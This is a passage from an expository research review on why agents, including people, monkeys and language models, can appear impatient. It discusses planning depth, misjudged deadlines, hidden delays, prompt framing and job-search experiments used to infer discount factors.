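where s is the number of steps to reach the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the expected walk to the exit if it is. The last term is the cost of continuing the search if the exit isn't there. A perfect planner has γ = 1, and a lower γ gives less weight to what happens after the first room.

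In one maze, two rooms were equally far away and equally likely to hide the exit. One was compact, so an exit there would be at most two steps away once the room came into view. The other was long, so an exit there could be six steps away. A perfect planner has no preference for which room to search first, because it has the same chance of ending up in either. About 70 percent of people searched the compact room first. The model with γ below 1 predicts this because it gives less weight to the long walk if that walk comes second.

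The researchers interpret this as limited planning, but someone who liked to put off a long walk would make the same choice. Their best evidence is that people with a higher fitted γ took longer over their first move and less time over later ones, as if they had planned the route in advance. The fitted relationship predicts about half a second more thinking before the first move at a γ of 1 than at a γ of 0. But it accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in thinking times, and impatient people may also think less before they act. In a second experiment with larger mazes, the model that best matched people's choices had no discounting and instead assumed that people misjudge probabilities.

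### When it pays to look less far ahead

An agent that is unsure how the world works can do better by planning less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors, which needn't be equal. The evaluation discount factor corresponds to patience. It is part of the agent's goal and determines how well the agent has done. The planning discount factor is a setting the agent uses while working out what to do.

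Suppose an agent that doesn't discount can take 4 points now or follow a longer route worth 3 points. It knows little about the route, so its estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 6 points. It will wrongly prefer the route a third of the time. Now suppose there are ten such routes, each worth 3 points, and the agent estimates each one independently. About 98 percent of the time, at least one will look better than 4 points, and the agent will choose the one it overestimates most. It would earn more by ignoring the long routes and taking the 4 points, even though it is perfectly patient.

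Jiang and colleagues prove that a higher planning discount factor exposes an agent to more of these errors. They count the policies that could be optimal, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. If the planning factor is 0, the only policy that can be optimal (barring ties) is to take the largest immediate reward everywhere. As the factor rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on where the agent believes its actions lead. In a task with 10 situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal when the factor is close enough to 1. With more candidates, an error in the agent's beliefs is more likely to make a bad policy look like the best one, which statisticians call overfitting.

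They also derive a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with a factor γ when its goal uses a higher factor γₑ. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first is the cost of being short-sighted:

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) × (the largest possible reward)

The first term falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from inaccurate beliefs, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data. An intermediate γ therefore tends to give the lowest limit on the total loss. The limit is very loose, though. If the largest reward is 1 and γₑ is 0.99, no agent can earn more than 100 in total, yet at γ = 0.9 the first term alone allows a loss of 90.

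Jiang and colleagues simulated an agent with an evaluation factor of 0.99 on random tasks with 10 situations and two actions. The agent used between 2 and 20 observations of each action to estimate where it led. As the planning factor rose, the agent's plans kept improving by its own estimates, but in the actual task they improved only up to a point and then got worse. The best planning factor was higher when the agent had more data.

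An accurate model of the world removes this advantage. Jiang, Singh and Tewari explain in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that planning less far ahead with such a model saves computation but risks a worse plan, and that the size of the loss depends on the structure of the task's rewards and transitions.

A patient agent with little data should therefore act as if it were impatient, and an observer could easily mistake its planning factor for its patience. As with Gabaix and Laibson's agents with noisy forecasts, this apparent impatience should shrink as the agent gains experience, from which it could learn where actions lead, what rewards they bring or when the task ends. An agent with a low evaluation factor has no such reason to change.

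Steffen and colleagues suggest that older adults may plan fewer moves ahead for this reason, if they are less certain of the map. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for language models that don't use their own deeper analysis. The rules of four-in-a-row are simple and fully known, so any unreliability would have to come from losing track of the pieces or mispredicting the opponent's replies. Chen and colleagues also consider that the models may be unable to carry values back through a long written analysis, or may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of searching.

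### How far newer models plan

Better performance doesn't always come from deeper planning. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe by rewarding good moves. The models found the best move at most 8 percent of the time before training and 27 to 76 percent of the time afterward. The trained models' internal activity contained clear traces of whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, but only weak traces of strategic situations, such as a threat that the player must block. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

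Those models can complete much longer tasks than their predecessors could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, and reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly.

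This is strong evidence of growing competence, but a time horizon doesn't measure lookahead depth. A model can finish a day's programming by making one change, running the tests, fixing what broke and moving on, without foreseeing much beyond the next change. But a board position may require a person to look six plies ahead in under a minute. Longer time horizons could come from looking further ahead, recovering better from mistakes, or knowing more about the work. Time horizons don't measure patience either, because METR scores a model on whether it completes the task and doesn't offer it a smaller reward for stopping early.

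The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America describes weaker results on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. Choosing a research direction is messy in this sense, and its payoff may take months to appear. A model that picks an easy project with quick results might look impatient when it has only misjudged which project would be more valuable.

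Researchers can't use the four-in-a-row method to measure how far the strongest closed models look ahead without the models' full reasoning traces. The method that van Opheusden and colleagues used on people needs only the moves. Applying it to current models would estimate how far they look ahead and provide the first comparison with people in this game that uses the same measure for both.

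## What if the agent is wrong about how long the task lasts?

A patient agent that looks far ahead will still take an early payoff if it believes the later one won't arrive in time. The agent with the wrong deadline took 4 points because it had miscounted the remaining rounds. An agent might also overestimate the chance that the task will be cut short, or misjudge how long each wait takes. These mistakes produce different patterns of choices.

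### A chance of ending acts like a discount factor

Suppose a game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, and a player gets no more points once it ends. An agent with no impatience multiplies each payoff by the chance that the game will still be running when the payoff arrives. That chance is 0.9 for a payoff one round away, 0.9² for a payoff two rounds away, and so on. These are the weights in the discounted sum with δ = 0.9, so the agent makes the same choices as one that has a discount factor of 0.9 and is certain the game will continue. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) point out in *Why wait?* that researchers in reinforcement learning often interpret the discount factor as the probability that the task continues for another step.

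If the task has a 10 percent chance of ending each round, 10 points three rounds away are worth 7.29 now, so the agent turns down the 4 points and waits. It would take the 4 if it believed the chance was above about 26 percent. If it believed the chance was 40 percent, it would value the 10 points at 2.16, just as the impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.6 does.

An agent's enacted discount factor is its own discount factor multiplied by the chance it assigns to the task continuing. An enacted factor of 0.6 could come from an agent that has a factor of 0.6 and expects no interruption, one that doesn't discount and expects a 40 percent chance of the task ending, or one that has a factor of 0.8 and expects a 25 percent chance. An observer who knows that the true chance is 10 percent might divide 0.6 by 0.9 and wrongly conclude that all three have a factor of 0.67. The observer should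 instead divide by the chance of continuing that the agent believes in, but the agent's choices don't reveal it.

An experimenter can separate the two causes by promising to award the 10 points even if the game ends early. The agent that feared an interruption should now wait, while the impatient agent should still take the 4.

### Losing count by one

A miscount usually affects far fewer choices. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, and in each round the player can take 4 points immediately or receive 10 points three rounds later. An agent that doesn't discount and counts correctly waits in rounds 1 to 17 and takes the 4 points in the last three rounds, for a total of 182 points.

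An agent that believes there are 19 rounds makes the same choices except in round 17, where it takes the 4 points, and it ends with 176. An agent that believes there are 21 makes a mistake only in round 18, where it waits for 10 points it never receives, and it ends with 178. An agent that expects a 40 percent chance of the task ending after each round takes the 4 points every time and ends with 80.

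An agent that miscounts the rounds by one looks patient for most of the game and makes its mistake near the end, whereas an agent that overestimates the risk of interruption looks impatient throughout. Experimenters can look for this difference if they record how many rounds remained at each choice. But a single offer may not show it. If the only large prize arrives in round 20, an agent that counts 19 rounds will ignore the prize from the start.

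The average length of a task is also not enough to predict what a patient agent should do. A game with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round lasts ten rounds on average. In the first round of that game, a patient agent should give a payoff three rounds away a weight of 0.729, which is the chance that the game lasts that long. If the game always lasts exactly ten rounds, the weight should be 1. An agent told only that games last "about ten rounds" could reasonably assume either kind of game.

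### When taking the early payoff is right

An agent that correctly judges the risk of interruption isn't making a mistake when it takes an early payoff. Tannira and Bettencourt give a general rule that the agent should wait while the reward's percentage growth rate is higher than the discount rate, and take the reward when the two rates become equal. Their discount rate includes the chance of losing the reward as well as any impatience.

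In one of their examples, a reward grows by the same amount at every step, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The reward grows by about 20 percent per step at step 5 but only 5 percent at step 20, so step 20 is the best time to collect it. If the agent has to choose between collecting at step 15 and at step 20, it waits, because the reward will be 33 percent larger and an increase of 28 percent is enough to justify a five-step delay. If it has to choose between steps 20 and 25, it collects at step 20, because the reward will grow by only 25 percent. The agent's discount rate is the same in both choices, and if the 5 percent comes entirely from risk, the agent isn't impatient in either. But an observer might think it had become less patient, because it accepted a five-step delay in the first choice and rejected one in the second.

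Slower growth in a reward affects choices in the same way as steeper discounting, and uncertainty about that growth can too. In Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, a risk-averse agent subtracts a penalty from the reward's average growth, equal to half its risk aversion times the variance of the growth. If an investment grows by 5 percent a year on average with a volatility of 20 percent, an agent with a risk aversion of 2 subtracts 4 percentage points and treats the investment as growing by 1 percent. A 2 percent yearly risk of losing everything is then enough to make the agent cash out now.

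They apply similar reasoning to poverty. Someone who can barely afford food can't give up much spending today, however good the return. A standard test would record a very high discount rate, even if this person cared about the future as much as a rich person does.

*Why wait?* is a theoretical paper and doesn't measure how much each of these causes contributes to real choices. The risk of death alone is too small to explain most measured impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt note that it predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals.

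### The delay that animals overlook

Many laboratory studies have made animals look extremely impatient. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. If the next trial began right after the reward, an animal could sensibly choose the small reward to get more trials. Researchers therefore add a delay after each reward, longer after the small one, so that every trial takes the same time. The larger reward then always provides more food per minute, but animals often choose the smaller one.

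Agents may choose a smaller, earlier reward because they don't notice the delay added after it. Suppose a monkey can have 2 drops of juice after one second or 3 drops after four seconds, and each trial lasts six seconds. The larger reward yields 0.5 drops per second and the smaller one 0.33. But a monkey that assumes the next trial always begins two seconds after the reward would calculate 3/6 = 0.5 for the larger reward and 2/3 = 0.67 for the smaller one. It would choose the smaller reward even though it was trying to get as much juice as possible.

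A monkey that wrongly assumes a delay of x seconds after every reward looks exactly like a hyperbolic discounter. It values a reward r that arrives after t seconds at r/(x + t), which ranks the options in the same order as the hyperbolic formula r/(1 + kt) with k = 1/x. If it assumes a delay of two seconds, it would appear to have a k of 0.5 per second. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014) reviews this equivalence and the experiments that followed from it.

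In *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* (2010), Pearson, Hayden and Platt tested whether making the delay visible would change monkeys' choices. Two rhesus monkeys chose between bars on a screen by looking at them. A colored stripe on each bar showed the amount of juice, and the length of the bar above the stripe showed the wait, between 0.5 and 6 seconds. The bar shrank as time passed. In the standard version, the screen went blank after the monkey got its juice. In another version, the rest of the bar kept shrinking until the trial ended, so the monkey could see the remaining delay.

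In the standard version, the two monkeys had k values of 0.48 and 0.22 per second, so a reward lost half its value in about two to five seconds. When they could see the delay after the reward, k fell to 0.11, and to 0.04 when they also had to keep looking at the bar for it to shrink. A reward then took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to lose half its value. The monkeys' preference for getting juice sooner presumably hadn't changed, so much of their apparent impatience came from the hidden delay.

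With only two monkeys, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. When the two versions alternated within a session, the monkeys behaved the same in both. Their discounting fell only after whole sessions used the visible delay, and it rose again when the standard version returned. The monkeys seem to have needed time to learn what the extra part of the bar meant.

In 2013, Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden ran three experiments that tested the explanation without showing the monkeys the delay. As Namboodiri and colleagues describe, the first compared the standard task, in which every trial took the same time, with a version that randomly shuffled the delays after the reward. The monkeys' choices barely differed, so they apparently hadn't learned which delay went with which reward. The second added a small extra reward at the end of the delay, the same size for both options. This gave the monkeys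 a reason to notice the delay, and they chose the larger reward more often.

In the third experiment, the delay after the reward was the same for both options, and the researchers varied it from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys looked more patient when this delay was longer, as they would if they were maximizing juice per second. But they acted as if the delay was always shorter than it was.

Why they underestimated it is unclear. Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that a faulty sense of time is the full explanation, because animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately in other tasks. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that animals pay less attention to time after a reward because nothing they do then affects the outcome. The results could also mean that the animals look ahead only as far as the next reward, which would be a weakness in planning. In either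 case, k measures something other than patience.

In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) found a contrast between monkeys' choices in the standard task and in foraging, which the overlooked delay could also help explain. Equations for the best time to leave a patch of food predicted the monkeys' foraging well, even though they contain no measure of patience. The monkeys' k from the standard task predicted it poorly. A monkey that was more patient than usual in one task on a given day was no more likely to be so in the other.

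Overlooked delays may not explain all impatience in animals, however. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* compares rats' preference for immediate rewards with their habit of staying too long at a food source that is running out.

### Do people with a fast internal clock wait less?

Overestimating a wait can also make an impatient person seem more impatient than they are. Someone who discounts by 5 percent per second but feels 15 seconds pass for every 10 on the clock will appear to discount by about 7.4 percent per second. Some psychologists have therefore suggested that people with faster internal clocks are less willing to wait. Earlier studies supported this, but they mostly used imagined delays, such as receiving money in several months.

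*Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* (George, Moll and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with waits that people actually experienced. First, 226 adults pressed a key when they thought 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds had passed. They then spent 20 minutes choosing either 2 to 8 points after one second or 12 points after 2 to 16 seconds. They also answered a survey about hypothetical sums of money.

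In the points task, how much delays put people off was almost unrelated to how fast their internal clocks ran (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or how consistent the clocks were (0.06). For the survey, the correlation with clock speed was 0.13, in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A weak relationship is still possible, but a strong one is very unlikely. The points task and the survey were also unrelated to each other (−0.05), so at least one of them is a poor measure of general patience.

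These results concern differences between people. A shared error in judging time could make everyone look less patient without producing any correlation, and the participants did tend to press the key slightly early.

The points task may also not measure patience very well. Participants had 20 minutes to collect as many points as they could. Waiting 16 seconds for 12 points instead of one second for 8 gained them 4 points but used up enough time for at least four more quick choices, so taking the smaller reward was often the better strategy even for someone with no impatience. George and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks might measure performance instead of preference. They respond that people varied widely even though they clearly knew the rewards and delays. But people who knew both may still have differed in how well they could work out how many points they would give up by waiting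 when time was limited.

### Do language models track the time they have left?

Wrong beliefs about time can also make an agent look too patient. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of language models negotiate job offer terms such as salary, vacation and start date. Each pair had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. The prompt explained this rule, so the models could roughly estimate the time left from the length of the conversation.

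Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, negotiated with each other under a time limit. When they learned the deadline only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4 percent). When each message also showed the seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32 percent). Their offers were about equally good in both cases, but the researchers estimated that the odds of accepting an offer were more than six times as high with the countdown. Without it, the models held out for a better deal until time ran out, which an observer could have mistaken for great patience.

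When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of minutes, the same model reached a deal 98 to 100 percent of the time, so a lack of negotiating skill doesn't explain the failures. Messages are easier to count than seconds, but a limit on messages also changes the best strategy, because a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one.

The countdown may have helped partly by reminding the models to hurry, and not only by telling them how much time was left. In another version, every message warned that the deadline was approaching and told the model to act with urgency, without stating the time left. This produced even more deals than the countdown. In May 2026, the researchers also tried repeating the original time limit in every message, and telling the models to estimate the time left before each move. The table shows how each change affected the share of negotiations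 that ended in a deal, compared with stating the deadline once. The countdown has two figures because the researchers ran it again alongside each of the other changes.

| Model | Time limit repeated | Model told to track time | Countdown shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 points | +12 points | +28 and +27 points |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 points | +34 points | +21 and +22 points |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 points | −2 points | +9 and +19 points |

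GPT-5.1-chat-latest could track time well enough when told to, but it didn't do so by default. GPT-5-mini gained nothing from the same instruction and seems to have needed to be told how much time was left. The results for other models were mixed. The countdown made a statistically clear difference in only five of the ten setups tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of whether it could track time. The researchers didn't test people on the same task. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

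Developers increasingly give agents a counter that shows how much of their budget remains. *W&D* (2026) gives one to an agent that researches questions online, following earlier work in which such prompts improved performance. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) states the budget in the prompt and then reports what remains after every step. An agent's apparent patience could therefore depend on whether the software around it includes a counter.

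### Asking the agent and showing it the answer

An experimenter can check whether a wrong belief caused an early choice by asking the agent how many steps remain, showing it the correct number, and seeing whether its choice changes. An agent might take the 4 points and say the game will end in two rounds. If it then waits once it learns the true length, its mistake explains the early choice. An agent that already knew the true length and takes the 4 points both times must have another reason, such as impatience, shallow planning or a fear that the game will end early.

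The question has to make clear what counts as a step, because an agent could know its step budget exactly and still misjudge how fast it is using it up. In one prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, each block of code the agent sends counts as one step, however many requests to apps it contains. In another, every request counts, including looking up instructions.

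Asking the agent how much work it thinks is left also helps. *BAGEN* (2026) prompts an agent with its limit in tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) and asks whether it can finish within that limit and how many more tokens it will need. An agent that knows it has five steps left but thinks a project needs eight will give up, and reminding it of the limit won't help.

Asking an agent how much time is left can change what it does, as it did when Sehgal and colleagues told GPT-5.1-chat-latest to estimate the time left. An experimenter can avoid this with a language model by copying the conversation just before the choice, then asking one copy how many steps remain and letting the other choose without being asked.

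A changed choice also doesn't prove that the agent had the wrong number in mind, because a counter can act as a reminder that time is limited. In the negotiations, a sense of urgency and knowledge of the time left both pushed the models toward a deal, so it was hard to tell which was responsible. The choice between 4 points now and 10 later avoids this problem. Urgency would push an agent to take the 4, while learning that enough rounds remain would push it to wait, so urgency can't be the reason if a counter makes the agent wait.

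A counter doesn't correct a wrong belief about the chance that the task will end early, but the experimenter can ask the agent to estimate that chance and then tell it the true one, as some job-search tasks do. Wrong beliefs about the length of a wait may take longer to correct, since Pearson and colleagues' monkeys changed their behavior only after whole sessions with the visible delay. If an agent doesn't change its choice after seeing the right information once, the experimenter should give it more practice before concluding that it is impatient.

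## When is a short-sighted action just what the prompt asked for?

An agent that knows how long the game lasts and can plan to the end will still take the 4 points if it thinks its job is to score now. The prompt can cause this by naming a near-term target, as it does for the agent told to maximize this round's score. It can also fail to specify which period counts, leaving the agent to guess, or invite the agent to answer as an ordinary person would. In each case, a short-sighted choice may reflect only how the agent read the prompt.

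### Stating the period that counts, or leaving it out

Everyday requests often include near-term targets. A programmer who tells a coding agent to "finish quickly" may get a small patch instead of a repair that would save work next month. The patch isn't evidence that the agent is impatient, because the programmer asked for speed.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can reverse a model's choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports a test in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, chose $500,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months. When the prompt also told it to pick the option with the greatest benefit over eight months, it chose the $20,000. An observer who ignored the added sentence would infer a discount factor above about 0.71 per year from the first choice and below 0.71 from the second.

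The researchers also gave 30 models a larger set of similar choices. When the prompt stated no period, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year investment 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88 percent of the time. When the prompt stated a period of five years or less, Claude Opus 4.7 never chose it and GPT-5.4 chose it at most 3 percent of the time. For periods of one to five years, rejecting it was correct, since only the six-month investment would pay out in time.

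When the prompt doesn't state a time period, there is no correct answer, and irrelevant details such as the order of the options can decide the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever investment was listed second. It chose the ten-year investment 94 percent of the time when that investment was second and only 17 percent when it was first, so its overall rate of 55 percent shouldn't be read as moderate patience. The order made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7's choices, so its preference for the long-term investment is more believable.

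Tasks with many rounds add another ambiguity. Suppose each round starts with a new message, "score as many points as you can". An agent could reasonably take this to mean points in the whole game or points in this round. Taking the 4 points is right if the message means this round, but a mistake for a patient agent if it means the whole game.

### A marshmallow test for language models

In the original marshmallow test, published in 1972, preschoolers could earn a second treat by waiting 15 minutes before eating the first. Scientific American's *To Predict Success in Children, Look Beyond Willpower* reports that they waited six minutes on average. It also quotes the researcher Celeste Kidd, who warns that willpower alone does not determine how long children wait.

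*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, adapted the test for language models. Each minute, an agent either waited or ate its marshmallow, and eating ended the run. The researchers ran 19,200 agents across 64 conditions. They varied the agent's age (child, adult, senior or unstated), its desire for marshmallows (craving, liking, neutral or unstated), whether it was alone or could see what other agents did, and whether it "must" or "may" follow certain instructions. In total, 24.1 percent of agents ate at some point, including about 12.5 percent that ate at the start, and the rest waited to the end.

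The "must" instruction required agents to use a tool for asking themselves questions before deciding, but it did not order them to wait. The "may" instruction made using the tool optional. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) published prompts for the same 64-condition design in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, and ran it 84,540 times with eight models. The table shows how each condition multiplied the odds of eating in any given minute.

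| Comparison | NeurIPS 2025 benchmark | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Must use the questioning tool, compared with may | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Alone, compared with seeing other agents' actions | 0.78 | 0.99 (no clear effect) |
| Child, compared with adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes marshmallows, compared with craves them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about marshmallows, compared with craves them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
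| Desire unstated, compared with craves them | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The questioning tool had a modest effect. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of eating each minute, it would have an 18 percent chance of eating within 20 minutes. Multiplying the per-minute odds by 1.42 would raise that to 25 percent, and multiplying them by 1.10 would raise it to 20 percent. More deliberation therefore didn't help agents wait, although Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that questions about a marshmallow may have drawn attention to it.

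The personas mattered far more. If an agent playing an adult had a 0.1 percent chance of eating each minute, it would have a 2 percent chance of eating within 20 minutes. For an agent playing a child, the chance would be 72 percent using the benchmark's figure or 16 percent using Bogdanov and colleagues'. When the benchmark's researchers removed both the ages and the levels of desire, nearly every agent waited to the end.

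The published rules describe the payoffs but include no instruction to get as many marshmallows as possible. When a model is told that it is a child who craves marshmallows, playing that child is a reasonable interpretation of the task, and eating early fits the role. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of personas "may reflect prompt-induced objectives rather than intrinsic model traits". Early eating in this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is impatient.

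The timing of some choices also doesn't fit impatience. An agent willing to wait 20 minutes for a second marshmallow should be even more willing when only five minutes remain. This holds for exponential and hyperbolic discounting, so an impatient agent should eat at the start or not at all. If its choices are noisy, it should lapse less often as the end approaches. But for two of the eight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505, the chance of eating rose again near the end.

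Among agents that ate in the last few minutes, 19.7 percent gave written reasons such as exhaustion or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely reproduced the way people talk about self-control, though the growing record of minutes waited may also have prompted such reasons.

Waiting until the end doesn't reveal much about patience either. Any discount factor above about 0.97 per minute makes two marshmallows after 20 minutes worth more than one now. The marshmallow test is also famous, so a model might have learned that waiting counts as success.

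### Telling a model to be future-oriented

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested how far an instruction could shift the choices of 12 models. Each model saw eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell by a cent per question, from 20 cents to 13, and the model reported the first question where it would choose to wait. The prompt told the model to be "future-oriented" in some runs and "present-oriented" in others.

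The researchers converted the answers into discount factors, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference between the two prompts was 0.33. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that difference, and the other ten models fell well short. Some, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented.

One short instruction could shift the estimate for DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini across most of the scale. Their answers also changed with the role they were given, with both favoring later payments as a finance minister and earlier ones in a national disaster.

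The instruction moved the other ten models less, but this does not show that they had firm preferences. GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied so much that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the models to random number generators. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, but a model can do that by repeating a standard response or by having a stable preference.

### Answering as a typical person

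Mazyaki and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek's model switched at question 7, giving up 14 cents to get 20 cents later. When they asked how it knew, it replied that it had no personal preferences and had "simulated what a likely human response would be". When given the questions again, it switched at question 5, where the earlier payment was 16 cents, and said that both answers were common among people. The two answers imply discount factors of roughly 0.7 and 0.8 for the same delay. Models from the Qwen and Gemini families also described their answers as typical human ones.

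If these accounts are accurate, the experiment measured the models' estimates of how impatient people are. But a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. The explanation from DeepSeek's model included a calculation that put the increase from 14 to 20 cents at about 30 percent, when it is 43 percent.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives clearer examples of explanations that don't match choices. Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user in treatment, wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. In another question, it argued for taking $47 today whether the alternative was $924 or $925 in 160 days, but it chose the $47 only when the alternative was $924.

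Some researchers explicitly ask models to imitate people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assume they were survey participants. Because the models sometimes objected that an AI has no preferences, the researchers inserted a reply into the conversation in which the model agreed to take part. This suited their aim of testing whether models could stand in for people in surveys. Both models were less patient than people, but this result can't show how they would choose outside that role.

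Researchers can't correct for role-playing by assuming that it always makes a model less patient. In studies of people, heroin users discount delayed rewards about twice as steeply as others. Yet when Qwen3-8B played a heroin user and reasoned before answering, it chose the later payment in 22 of 27 questions, often reasoning that waiting would support recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had immediately.

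An experimenter can check whether a model is imitating people by asking one copy what most people would choose and another what it would choose itself. If the answers match across many questions, the model may be giving a typical human answer in both cases. The experimenter can then tell the model to answer as an AI and see whether its choices change. Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini favored later payments when answering as an AI.

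### What if the tendency survives rewording?

Some would argue that if a model takes early payoffs however the prompt is worded, that tendency is a disposition worth measuring, whatever its cause. People's patience also depends partly on upbringing and example, but it is still theirs. Users often don't say what time period matters to them, so a model's default affects the help they get.

This is a good reason to measure such tendencies, and research on another kind of framing shows how. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether models gave different advice when the same odds were described as gains or as losses. The type of recommendation changed 36.8 percent of the time with the original prompts and 34.2 percent with conversational paraphrases. Both figures were well above the variation from repeating the same prompt, so neither chance nor one particular template explains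 the effect.

Paraphrasing a prompt can also reveal that a result depends on wording. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) rewrote the prompts for simulated study participants in two ways without changing their information. Scores varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across the three wordings. A difference in apparent patience that is smaller than the spread across paraphrases is weak evidence of a real difference.

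A tendency that persists when the prompt is paraphrased isn't necessarily a preference. "Finish quickly", "be fast" and "don't take long" all ask for the same thing, so an obedient agent would respond to them in the same way. The experimenter also needs to test neutral prompts that leave out urgency, personas and requests to answer as a survey participant. If the agent stops making short-sighted choices under these prompts, the original prompt probably caused them.

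But no wording is perfectly neutral. In the investment choices, details such as whether an individual or a committee was deciding changed some models' preference for the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points. So it is better to use several neutral wordings, vary the order of the options, and report how much the results differ.

After an agent takes the 4 points, the experimenter should also ask a copy of it whether its goal was to maximize this round's score, maximize the total, or act like a typical player. The answer is only a clue, like DeepSeek's account of its choices. If the answer is this round's score, the experimenter can check it by asking the agent to maximize the total instead. If the answer is the total, and the agent takes the 4 points under every neutral wording, the prompt is a less likely explanation, but impatience, shallow planning and a wrong belief about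 the deadline remain possible.

A tendency can also be stable because a model always reads vague requests the same way. A model that takes "do well" to mean "do well now" has a disposition that its developers should know about, but it should disappear when the prompt states the whole objective.

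## What can be concluded when the objective is fully stated?

When a prompt states the whole objective, an experimenter can calculate the correct choices and compare them with what the agent does. Job search is a useful task for this because a worker who takes a poor offer today gives up the chance of a better one later. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave language models this task and inferred a discount factor from the offers the models accepted.

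Their prompt describes an unemployed worker who collects a fixed benefit and gets one job offer each day. If the worker accepts, the benefit stops and the worker earns the offered wage every day from then on. The prompt gives the size of the benefit, the average offer, how widely offers vary, and the worker's daily chance of dying. It also states an objective, "maximize your lifetime income". The model sees one offer and answers yes or no. The researchers repeated this with different offers to find the lowest one the model would accept, which economists call its reservation wage.

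Lifetime income is a plain total, so the risk of death is the only reason to discount. If that risk is 1 percent a day, the correct discount factor is 0.99. But the models' choices implied average discount factors between about 0.2 and 0.8.

Cook and colleagues had expected language models to be impatient, because training rewards them for satisfying users quickly. But these numbers are extreme if they describe patience. Even at a discount factor of 0.8 per day, income a month away has about a thousandth of the weight of income today.

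### The lowest offer worth taking

The researchers' calculation starts from the value of an offer w to a worker with a discount factor of δ per day:

V(w) = the larger of w / (1 − δ) and b + δ × (average value of tomorrow's offer)

The first amount is what accepting is worth: w today, δ × w tomorrow and so on, which adds up to w / (1 − δ). The second is what rejecting is worth, namely the benefit b today plus the chance to decide again tomorrow. The two are equal when the offer is exactly the reservation wage, R. Rejecting is therefore worth the same as a job that pays R, and the worker can count on getting either tomorrow's offer or the equivalent of R, whichever is higher. Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives

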